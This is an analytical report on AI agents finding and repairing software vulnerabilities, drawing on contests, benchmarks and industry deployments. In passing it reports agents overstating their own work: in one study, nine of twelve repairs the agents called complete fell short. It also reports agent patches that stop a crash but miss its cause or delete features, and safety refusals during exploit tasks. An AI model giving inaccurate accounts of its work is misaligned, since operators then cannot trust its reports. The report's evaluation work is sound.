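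This is good evidence that models and fuzzers complement each other, but it also shows that many planted flaws were easy to find. In some projects the organisers wanted to test patching more than searching, so they planted flaws that a fuzzer could find. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on traditional fuzzing and spent only about $1,100 on language models, but found the second-largest number of flaws.

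The teams also had help that real projects may lack. Every scored challenge came with fuzz targets, and the organisers excluded five that had none. Most of GStreamer's code went untested for years because it lacked such targets, so a system that needs ready-made ones would have left the same code untested. The code changes that contained planted flaws were also fairly short, at 163 to 1,407 lines.

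In other respects, the final probably understated what the systems could do. One Wireshark challenge produced about a terabyte of files, and Trail of Bits and Theori scored little after it, probably because their systems ran out of disk space. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied standard methods reliably would have reached the top three, so the ranking is weak evidence about which search method is best. The systems also used models from mid-2025, well before Claude Mythos Preview.

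### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Team Atlanta expected different patching agents to succeed on different flaws, so its system, Atlantis, ran several in turn until one produced a patch that passed the tests. In the final, the best single agent produced passing patches for 29 flaws, compared with 42 for all the agents together. On an earlier practice set, Aider, a fairly simple open-source tool, fixed one flaw when every more elaborate agent that tried it failed.

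The organisers then inspected the patches by hand and accepted 31 of the 42. Some of the other 11 may have been duplicates, since Zhang and colleagues count 37 patches after removing duplicates. Even then, six of the winning team's 37 patches, or 16%, would be wrong.

Wrong patches can be hard to notice because they do stop the crash. When Zhang and colleagues tried two general patching agents on the planted flaws, 38% of one agent's patches that passed automatic checks were wrong, as were 46% of the other's. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours along their edges.

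The organisers had planted the same kind of mistake at five places in Shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship. Several systems recognised the pattern and patched flaws they hadn't proved existed. A maintainer might do the same after seeing one report.

### Real flaws in the contest programs

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. This was partly by design, since eight challenges contained no planted flaws and existed only to test whether the systems would find real ones. DARPA counted 18 real flaws in August 2025, six in C programs and 12 in Java. The teams supplied patches for 11, all in Java. The maintainers of one C program had independently found and fixed one of the others.

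Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects. Every finalist found at least one, and 12 of the 25 (48%) were patched, compared with 80% of the planted flaws that the teams found. The numbers are small, and the real flaws differed in language and type, but the gap suggests that success with planted flaws overstates how well these systems would do on ordinary software.

A correct patch earned points without a maintainer having to accept it or a user having to install it, so the 45-minute average covers only part of the time a real flaw stays open.

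### The systems after their release

All seven teams released their systems as open source, and DARPA and its partner agency ARPA-H, which funds health research, offered another $1.4 million to help put them to use. More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each depended on the contest's cloud set-up, which the organisers had shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and couldn't search a new project without its original environment. Three other teams had released standalone versions, though, and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally.

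Cost was another obstacle. Chin and colleagues warn that running a single system can cost over $1,000 an hour without a budget limit. A volunteer project couldn't afford that for long, even if someone else had done the engineering.

Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Atlantis, built a common framework that runs such systems on an ordinary machine and caps their spending. They moved Atlantis to it and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. This is better evidence of practical value than the contest scores, because the software was real and OSS-Fuzz was already testing it. But the sample is small, and it doesn't show how much Atlantis would find in a project without fuzz targets.

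### Contests and rankings that include people

AI agents compete directly with people in bug bounties, in which software owners pay outsiders to report flaws. In June 2025 XBOW, a company that sells an AI agent for testing web applications, announced that its agent had reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a large bounty platform. The ranking depends on both the number and severity of accepted reports, so an agent that tests hundreds of websites can overtake a specialist who finds a few very hard flaws. XBOW's result is therefore good evidence that agents can produce many useful reports, but much weaker evidence that they match the best people.

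Rankings also leave out the time owners spend rejecting bad reports. Chin and colleagues note that curl shut down its bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers with unconfirmed findings.

Pwn2Own sets a higher standard than most bug bounties. The flaws must be previously unknown (STAR Labs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026), and entrants must demonstrate a working exploit, so a harmless crash or a mistaken guess earns nothing.

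At the Berlin contest in May 2026, researchers used 47 zero-days and won $1,298,250. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the winning team, DEVCORE, took $505,000 of this. The October contest in Ireland had more than 60 entries, including a record number for phones, according to *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026). *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports that researchers there revealed 98 zero-days and won $1,262,000. The targets at both contests included AI coding agents.

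Prizes averaged about $27,600 per flaw in Berlin and $12,900 in Ireland. The organisers set the prizes and the products were different, so the drop doesn't show that flaws became cheaper to find between May and October. Berlin focused on business software, while the Irish contest included printers and smart speakers alongside phones. Exploits for Google's Pixel 10 phone earned $560,000 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*), which was 44% of all the prize money.

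We can't tell from the totals how many of these flaws AI agents helped to find, but they show that skilled researchers could still break into products from large companies months after those companies began using agents to search their own code. Google was scanning Android continuously, yet its newest phones earned contestants more than any other target at the contest in Ireland.

The organisers report the flaws to the manufacturers, who have 90 days to release patches before the details become public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*.

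## How well machines repair what they find

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge decided whether each patch was correct, but no opponent tried to get round it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real contest by giving AI agents the same flaws to attack and to repair. In some experiments, an attacking agent could read the patch and respond. Whether the attacker or the defender came out ahead depended on the flaw, the model and the harness, and a patch often had to do more than stop the first exploit.

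### The same 209 flaws from both sides

The largest part of the study uses 209 publicly disclosed memory errors from 46 code repositories. Three agents tried both to attack and to repair each flaw, using the same diagnostic crash report for both tasks. An attack succeeded if it reproduced the visible signs of the known exploit, which didn't require taking over a computer. The defender succeeded if the patched program compiled and no longer showed those signs, without having to show that the program still worked as intended.

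The gap between the roles is the number of repairs minus the number of attacks, divided by the number of flaws. For GPT-5.5, running in the open-source harness OpenCode, it is

(178 − 201) / 209 = −11.0 percentage points

| System | Flaws attacked | Flaws repaired | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 | 178 | −11.0 | −18.0 to −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 | 120 | −22.5 | −38.0 to −6.8 |
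| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 | 175 | +6.7 | −1.8 to +15.1 |

The intervals are wide because flaws from one project tend to resemble each other, so 209 flaws from 46 repositories provide less information than 209 unrelated ones. The first two intervals are entirely below zero. The third includes zero, so GPT-5.3-Codex's lead in repair could be due to chance.

Even if that lead is real, it is no reason for a defender to choose GPT-5.3-Codex. Its gap between attacks and repairs looks better than GPT-5.5's only because it attacked fewer flaws. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 made 40 more successful attacks but only three more successful repairs, although there were still 34 flaws left to repair. This fits the argument by Zhuo and colleagues that attacking is easier to train than repairing because success is easier to check. But two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

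The gap also doesn't show how many flaws an agent can attack but not repair, and these matter most to a defender. GPT-5.5 failed to attack only eight flaws, so it repaired at most eight that it couldn't attack. It must therefore have attacked between 23 and 31 that it couldn't repair. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that number could be anywhere from 1 to 34, despite its overall lead.

Some kinds of flaw were much harder to repair than others. Opus 4.7 successfully attacked all 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, but repaired only 11. Of 30 flaws in which a program writes outside its memory, GPT-5.3-Codex successfully attacked 23 and repaired 29. The breakdown is approximate because a language model assigned these types, and a second model reviewed only 88 of the 209 flaws.

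### Flaws with no published answer

A model may have seen the fix for a public flaw during training. To reduce this problem, Heldt and colleagues built five more test environments whose flaws had no public advisory or fix. Four are based on flaws the team had investigated, including some that it had reported privately and that were still unpatched. The fifth is a protocol variant that the team constructed. The team withheld the names of the programs.

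Seven systems attempted these tasks, with a three-hour limit. Ordinary programs, rather than AI judges, scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit. This time a repair also had to preserve the program's normal functions.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
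| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Scores were higher for repair in two environments and for attack in three, and the average gap (repair minus attack) is −0.164. That average deserves little weight, because the two roles were marked differently, and half marks for a repair may not be as hard or as easy to earn as half marks for an attack. The zero scores are more informative. In two environments, none of the seven systems earned any credit for a repair, though some could attack the same flaw. Across the environments, four systems averaged more than 0.5 for attack, while the best average for repair was 0.315.

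On a separate set of cryptographic tasks, the result was reversed, with repair ahead by 0.596 in one environment and 0.204 in another.

Averages like these can reverse when one environment is removed. In a smaller experiment with GPT-6 Sol, repair led attack by 0.067 over 15 matched pairs of runs, but without environment A, attack led by 0.167 over the remaining 12. Hints about where to look in the source code and detailed instructions for the agent to review its own work each improved only one of nine matched repairs.

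The agents were also poor judges of their own repairs. In a sample of execution records, agents described 12 repairs on the nonpublic tasks as complete, but nine of these received less than full marks. Heldt and colleagues don't treat this as deliberate deception, but an operator can't rely on an agent's own report that a flaw is gone.

Heldt and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. They chose software they knew well enough to verify and agents that had done well in earlier security tests, so neither is a random sample. They have no exact record of their rule for when to stop collecting data. A flaw without a public fix could still have entered a model's training data by another route. Because some of the flaws may still be unfixed, other researchers need permission to rerun the nonpublic tests.

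### When the attacker answers the patch

Heldt and colleagues also asked whether a program was safe once the original exploit had stopped working. They looked at 524 intervals in which the code didn't change, the original exploit failed and somebody tried at least one other exploit. Another exploit worked in 92 of them (17.6%).

Some intervals ended while the defender was still partway through the work, and many came from the same sessions, so the figure isn't a failure rate for finished patches. It could also be too low, because a program that withstood the exploits tried against it may still be vulnerable to others.

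The most lopsided result comes from repeated rounds between an attacker and a defender, both using GPT-5.6 Sol. The defender changed the code, and the attacker could read the change before responding. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted new code. Both of the defender's wins came in environment A.

The attacker won 115 rounds, but it also won if the defender's change failed to compile or broke the program. Heldt and colleagues examined the state of the patch closely in only five selected rounds, so we don't know how many working patches the attacker got round. In at least one of the five, the patch stopped the original exploit and the attacker then found a way past it. The rounds also continued the same sessions, so a defender that had misunderstood the flaw could lose many times for that one reason. The experiment does show that this agent could very rarely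 produce a repair that compiled, kept the program working and held against an opponent that could read it.

Attackers can also read the patches for open-source software, but they usually can't read those for a bank's private web application, so some defenders face an easier test than the one in the experiment.

### Why an earlier test favoured defenders

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, May 2025) reported a much more encouraging result. It used 40 flaws from 25 real systems, and organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. Agents had three attempts at each of three tasks: finding a flaw without help, exploiting one from a full description, and patching one.

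OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, patched 90% of the flaws when it ran the company's o3 model, but exploited only 47.5% and found 12.5%. With figures like these it is tempting to say that the models were better defenders than attackers. But Zhang, Ji and colleagues also ran o3, and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simpler harness of their own:

| Model and harness | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---:|---:|
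| o3 in Codex | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3 in the simple harness | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the simple harness | 67.5% | 60.0% |

In both cases the defender's lead disappears with the simple harness. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex and Claude Code did better at patching because their makers designed them for writing code, and their tools for reading and editing files don't necessarily help with an exploit. Codex with o3 also refused to continue 14.1% of the time on safety grounds, which may have lowered its attack score. A lead that depends on the harness or on refusals gives defenders only weak protection, because a criminal could choose a different harness or a model that refuses less.

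The flaws also differed from those in the later study. In one BountyBench example, a user of Lunary, a platform for building AI applications, could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it. An agent fixed this by adding one condition to one line. A memory error, by contrast, can originate far from the crash, in which case a small change where the program fails may fix nothing.

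BountyBench accepted a patch if one prepared exploit stopped working and routine checks still passed. Zhang, Ji and colleagues warn that a patch could pass and still break something else or leave part of the flaw open, and later researchers found that this happens often.

### Patches that stop the crash but miss the cause

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) began with SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 repair tasks that tests each patch by rerunning only the input that caused the original crash. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks, but there were two reasons to doubt that the problem was solved.

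About a quarter of the patches from three leading agents were nearly identical to the patches that human developers had written, which suggests that the models recalled some of them. The agents also differed from the developers in where they made changes. A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program failed, but the mistake may be somewhere else. On 92 tasks, the developers had fixed a function outside that list, yet 64% of Codex's patches for these tasks changed a function on it.

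For example, the agent stopped a reported crash in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language, without correcting the old flaw that caused it. One part of mruby translates a program into simple instructions, and another part runs them. The translator should pack the arguments of a long call into a list, but a wrong number in its code made it skip this step in one case. The part that runs the instructions then treated an ordinary value as a list and read outside its memory. The developers corrected the number. The agent only added a check where the crash happened, so similar calls still failed, and others ran with the wrong arguments without raising an error.

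Shen and colleagues then built a harder test from 213 flaws in 32 projects. They chose only flaws whose proper fix was in code the crash report did not mention, moved them into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would no longer fit. To pass, a patch had to prevent crashes from the original input and related ones, give the same output as a carefully checked reference patch on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests.

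| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Fully correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 45.3% |

Codex stopped 207 crashes but properly repaired only 126 of the flaws, so 81 of its apparently successful patches (39%) were wrong. Half of the wrong patches added a narrow check near the crash that other inputs could avoid. Some agents removed the code that crashed, along with the feature it provided. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, for example, one agent deleted the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections.

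Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. For 67 of the 213 flaws, none of the 11 agents produced a correct patch. The whole experiment cost about $6,500, or $2.77 per attempt and about $6 per correct patch. Those figures leave out the work of telling correct patches from wrong ones, which needed a reference patch that doesn't exist when a flaw is new.

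The test probably understates how well agents would repair ordinary flaws, since it includes only flaws whose cause lies outside the crash report. Fewer than a third of the flaws in SEC-bench were of this kind. But the strict checks still missed some bad patches. Shen and colleagues inspected Codex's accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% left part of the cause in place, which would lower its true repair rate to about 55%.

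Human reviewers can see differences between patches that tests miss. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared Codex with their own tool, Kumushi, on 178 flaws in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*. Before writing a patch, Kumushi spends up to 12 hours generating variants of a crash to find which code they share. Automated tests found no significant difference between the two tools. Experts who didn't know which tool had written which patch then compared 144 pairs. They preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and judged the other 37 pairs equal.

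Developers also write incomplete fixes. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who know a program well often fix the symptom rather than the cause, and *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete fixes in the widely used Python packages PyYAML, Pillow and Django, one of which later let attackers run their own code. PatchBench's 59% shows that agents need supervision, but not that they are worse than people, because PatchBench didn't measure how often developers given the same time would have passed its checks.

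Agents have improved quickly, as far as results from different tests can be compared. Meta, introducing its own repair test, cites an early Google project that fixed 15% of the crashes it tried. *Helpful or Harmful* (2026) reports that the best of twelve models in VulnRepairEval fixed 21.7% of 23 Python flaws. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) found that 24.8% of 319 AI-written patches for Java flaws were fully correct, while just over half failed both the security and functional tests. The newer agents in PatchBench usually stop the original crash, but many of their patches change what the program does, and a maintainer could easily overlook those changes.

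Specialised repair systems also seem to have lost their advantage as models improved. Atlantis, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, solved 48.4% of PatchBench's tasks with newer models than it had in the contest. It did better than five of the general coding agents but clearly worse than the three in the table. Shen and colleagues partly blame fixed procedures that once made up for weaker models but now get in the way. Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, tried ten combinations of model and harness on crashes from the contest in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) and concluded that the choice of model now matters more than the harness, according to Shen and colleagues. In BountyBench, by contrast, the harness decided which role came out ahead.

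The newest models may do better still. In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that Google's model had scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro and that Google was offering it first to vetted defenders. Given the PatchBench results, that score is hard to interpret without knowing how strictly SEC-bench Pro checks each patch.

### Automated patching in use

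Companies already use agents to write real patches, usually with a person approving each one. Google DeepMind announced one such agent, CodeMender, in October 2025. Popa and Flynn (2025) reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months. The agent uses a debugger and other analysis tools to look for the cause of a flaw, and a second model compares the old and new code to catch unintended changes. Researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project.

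CodeMender can also change code before anyone finds a flaw in it. Popa and Flynn describe how it added instructions to parts of libwebp, a common image library, that make the compiler insert checks on memory use. Attackers had exploited a memory error in libwebp to break into iPhones in 2023. Popa and Flynn say these checks would have made that flaw unusable to attackers, along with most similar ones in the parts CodeMender changed. The checks work without anyone finding the cause of each flaw, so they avoid the weakness that PatchBench exposed.

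In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service. C and C++ projects can now receive a proposed patch with the report of a memory error. Kilian and Ingram say the system checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functional tests. PatchBench suggests that such checks let many wrong patches through, so it matters that Google's engineers also review the patches. They do this only during the trial period.

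Google uses AI to draft Chrome patches, write tests and review proposed fixes before engineers look at them. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. Google doesn't say how many of those patches an AI wrote. Since AI also found many of the bugs, the total doesn't show how much faster each repair became.

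OpenAI released a preview of Codex Security in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the agent first works out what an attacker might want from a system, then searches for flaws, tests them in an isolated environment where it can, and proposes fixes. For the last 30 days of testing, it-daily reports that the agent found 792 critical flaws and 10,561 serious ones in over 1.2 million code changes. These figures don't include how many patches customers accepted.

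Anthropic says customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, which scans their code and suggests fixes. In the study by Heldt and colleagues, the same model's patches stopped the known exploit for only 120 of 209 flaws. Both figures can be right, since customers can reject bad patches, try again or finish the work themselves. But Anthropic doesn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, how many suggested fixes customers rejected or how many patches later proved wrong.

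No public count of reverted patches seems to exist for any of the three tools. The nearest evidence is on ordinary code changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 267 changes by Claude Code that projects had accepted, and found that developers reversed 10.5% of them within 90 days, a rate not statistically significantly different from that for changes written by people. A wrong security patch may last longer than other mistakes, because a program with a flaw nobody is exploiting seems to work normally. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) begins to look for traces of coding agents in published security fixes, and says that little is known about the part agents play in them.

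### Why companies patch faster than volunteers

In the weeks when Claude Security's customers patched their 2,100 flaws, Anthropic was also reporting flaws to open-source projects. By then, those projects had patched 75 of the 530 most serious. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2,100 includes flaws of every severity and the projects had had little time to respond. Anthropic still thinks the customers patched faster, and attributes much of the difference to who owns the code.

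A company that scans its own program can keep the result private, give it to the people who wrote the code and release a fix without asking anyone. Codex Security found two flaws in OpenAI's own systems, for example, and the company's security team patched them within hours. When Anthropic finds a flaw in somebody else's project, it or a security firm usually has to reproduce the flaw, check that no fix exists and write a detailed report. Then a volunteer has to find time to read the report, confirm it and prepare a patch.

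An AI-written patch shortens this process only if checking it takes less work than writing one. Suppose a maintainer needs *r* hours to review a patch and *h* hours to write one by hand, and a share *q* of the proposed patches are correct. If the maintainer keeps reviewing patches until one is right, the agent saves time only when

*r* / *q* < *h*

Suppose a volunteer maintainer takes two hours to review a patch and five to write one (both figures are invented). In PatchBench, 61% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol that stopped the original crash were correct. At that rate, the maintainer spends 3.3 hours on review for each correct patch, about a third less than writing it would take. With the older GPT-5 in OpenHands, the rate was 44%, which saves only about half an hour. At the 25% that Al-Maamari found, each correct patch takes eight hours of review, so the maintainer would do better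 to ignore the agent. Kilian and Ingram say many projects have received large volumes of AI-written patches that took more effort to review than they were worth. Some projects now refuse all AI-written code, and CodeMender doesn't send them patches.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the maintainer recognises every wrong patch. It also shows why companies gain more from the same agent. A company with thorough tests and the original programmers at hand can review each patch faster, and it can pay more reviewers when an agent starts producing more patches. A project with one volunteer can't. Google's engineers are reviewing patches for OSS-Fuzz projects, but Kilian and Ingram call this a temporary measure.

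## Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Fixing flaws permanently weakens attackers only if flaws are few enough to run out. Fixing 90 flaws leaves attackers little to find in a program that has 100, but changes almost nothing in one that has 100,000. Developers writing new code may also add flaws as fast as others remove them.

Suppose that developers add *a* flaws a month and that maintainers find and fix a share *f* of all the flaws in the program each month. The number of flaws then settles at

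*a* / *f*

In an invented example, developers add 10 flaws to a program each month and maintainers fix 2% of the total, which settles at 500. If agents helped maintainers fix 20% a month instead, the total would eventually fall to 50. Maintainers would fix 100 flaws in the first month, about 40 in the sixth and 18 in the twelfth, and fixes would keep falling towards 10 a month. But if developers also used AI to write five times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, the total would fall only to 250, and fixes would level off at 50 a month.

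A jump in fixes is therefore what we should expect at first in either case. What happens afterwards is more informative.

### An argument against reporting flaws

Researchers disagreed about this long before AI agents existed. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether finding and publishing flaws does any good. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it too, and they break into machines whose owners haven't installed the patch. Call the harm from those break-ins *P*. If the person who found the flaw stays silent and nobody else finds it, there is no harm. If an attacker finds it, there is a period of secret attacks, with harm *S*, until somebody notices and publishes the flaw, which then causes harm *P* as well. If *p* is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, publishing reduces the expected harm only when

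*p* × (*S* + *P*) > *P*

Suppose, using invented figures, that secret attacks on a flaw would cost victims $2 million and attacks after its publication would cost them $10 million. If the flaw is kept secret and an attacker finds it anyway, victims eventually suffer both losses, or $12 million. Publishing then makes sense only if the chance that an attacker would find the flaw is above 83% (10/12). If flaws are so plentiful that attackers will almost never find the same one, publishing does more harm than good.

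Rescorla looked for signs that flaws were running out in a US government database, using 1,391 flaws whose age could be estimated. Reports about four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, showed no reliable decline over time. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates any decline, gave a curve on which people find half of the flaws in about 2.8 years. (The paper itself gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.)

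Even on that curve, Rescorla saw no net benefit in publishing. If attackers will find every flaw eventually, staying silent only delays the harm, but most people would rather suffer harm later than now. If harm counts for 3% less with each year of delay, publishing is worthwhile only when a flaw does at least 12% more harm if an attacker finds it first than if a researcher does. Rescorla doubted the difference was that large, partly because secret attacks tend to come to light quickly.

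The inequality is still useful, but its inputs have changed. Rescorla pointed out that automatic updates would reduce *P*. If they cut the $10 million in the example to $1 million, publishing makes sense once the chance of rediscovery is above 33%. A company that can fix a flaw without revealing it, as a web-based email provider can, may avoid most of *P*. Agents that turn patches into exploits within hours raise *P* again. Agents also raise *p* if they lead attackers to the same flaws.

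Critics already thought *p* was higher than Rescorla assumed. When one objected on a mailing list that people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that "hasn't received enough study".

### How OpenBSD's old code aged

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested Rescorla's conclusion on OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back through the project's records to find when each had entered the code. They found that 87 of the flaws (62%) were already in the first version they studied. That isn't surprising, since at least 61% of the code in the last version was unchanged from the first.

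Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In a statistical model fitted to the dates, the estimated gap between reports grew from about 20 days at the start to about 42 days at the end. By the model's estimate, people had found 68% of the old flaws, which would leave about 40. But progress was slow, and people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws.

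Ozment and Schechter attribute their disagreement with Rescorla largely to better data. The government database often omitted older versions that a flaw affected, so many flaws looked younger than they were. But Rescorla had argued that this error would exaggerate a decline, so correcting it may not explain why Ozment and Schechter found one. Their choice to study OpenBSD may matter more. Its developers searched for flaws deliberately, so flaws could have been running out there while other systems gained new ones as fast as they lost old ones.

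Later work supports the slow improvement. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, both up to 2020. They found that both projects became more secure with age, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than earlier ones did.

Both studies count only flaws that somebody had reported, and neither could measure how hard people were looking. The SACK flaw is missing from both because nobody had reported it. The estimate of 40 remaining flaws is best read as the number that people using 2005 methods would eventually have found. Anthropic's several dozen findings in OpenBSD came after two more decades of human searching. One search method can therefore run out of flaws to find while plenty remain for a better method.

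### How often two people find the same flaw

The rate at which independent parties find the same flaw, called the rediscovery rate, is indirect evidence of how many flaws there are. If a program has very many flaws that are equally hard to find, two people searching it will rarely find the same one. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure this rate.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. On average, a flaw remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years after the group found it. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.9% of the flaws over 90 days, about 5.8% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

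Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the records of software makers instead. They counted how many serious flaws had reports from at least two independent parties, and found higher rates:

| Software | Period | Serious flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
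| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Android had 287 serious flaws on record in 2016. A second party would have found 17 of them at a rate of 6%, but 63 at Android's own rate.

Much of the gap comes from the kinds of flaw in each study. The RAND collection held flaws that professionals had chosen to turn into working exploits, often with methods that other researchers didn't use. Software makers receive reports of many flaws that are easier to find, and some that nobody could exploit. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% of those one severity level below. Publicity also draws researchers to the same code. After a researcher announced a set of flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that plays media files, others found more there.

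The studies also measured different events. Ablon and Bogart asked how often the public learned of a flaw that a private group already had. Herr and colleagues asked how often two people reported the same flaw to the software's maker before a patch came out. People have little reason to report a flaw once it is patched, so this method misses later rediscoveries. It also misses rediscoveries that weren't recorded. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one, so this famous case isn't in the table.

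Mistakes can also push the count up. In an earlier version of the study, some of the Chrome duplicates were reports that Google's own fuzzing system had filed twice. Removing these and other errors lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

We can't infer the total number of flaws from either rate. Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL for years before two teams found it almost at once, which suggests that searchers sometimes look in the same place at the same time. A new AI model could cause this on a much larger scale, because thousands of people start searching popular programs with it in the same week.

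### Flaws that governments keep secret

Spies and police use zero-days to get into the devices of people they are watching. If a government reports a flaw to the software's maker, everyone gets a patch, but the government loses a way in. If it keeps the flaw secret, its citizens remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. The chance of rediscovery is therefore central to the choice, because a secret flaw is worth much less to a government whose rivals have it too.

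In the United States, officials from several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. They weigh its value for intelligence or police work against the damage it could do in other hands, including the chance that somebody else will find it. Outsiders don't know how many flaws the government holds or of what kind, which makes any estimate hard, as Herr and colleagues found. The July 2017 version of their study suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government had kept secret and others had rediscovered, but they removed that calculation in October.

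Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low rate of rediscovery in the RAND data. Flaws may be so plentiful that another one usually exists, so reporting one protects people only a little. Or they may be so hard to find that rivals will probably miss them. Either explanation would support keeping a stockpile, but some people would still report every flaw because the harm from a single rediscovery could be severe. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the RAND study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics worry most about rival states that find them in secret.

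Secrets can also be stolen. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept secret until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's tools. Herr and colleagues note that attackers had used only one of five serious flaws in that leak before it happened, but this low rate of rediscovery did not protect the hospitals that WannaCry hit.

Since September 2021, China has required a company that learns of a flaw in its product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The same rule forbids people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ministry can therefore learn of a flaw well before users can install a patch. If agents help companies find more flaws, the Chinese state will also learn of more flaws early.

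In response to AI discoveries of flaws, the US government has created a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate finding and fixing them, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026). A clearing house also collects knowledge of unpatched flaws in one place, so it matters who in the government can see the reports and whether they may use them.

Agents weaken one of the two arguments for stockpiling flaws. If an agent can find a flaw in OpenBSD that people missed for 27 years, a government can no longer count on its secret flaws being too hard for others to find. The other argument, that flaws are plentiful, is still unsettled. A government with strong agents of its own could replace lost flaws faster, so it might never run out even if it held each one for a shorter time.

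### The jump in fixes in 2026

Firefox has the clearest monthly record of security fixes. Willison transcribes a Mozilla chart that counts fixes from all sources and of every severity. Mozilla made between 17 and 31 fixes in every month of 2025. In 2026 it made 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

At least 271 of the April fixes came from Mozilla's work with Claude Mythos Preview, according to the security vendor Radware, and Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity. Up to 152 fixes came from elsewhere, which would be about seven times the monthly average for 2025, so the rise doesn't come only from one restricted model.

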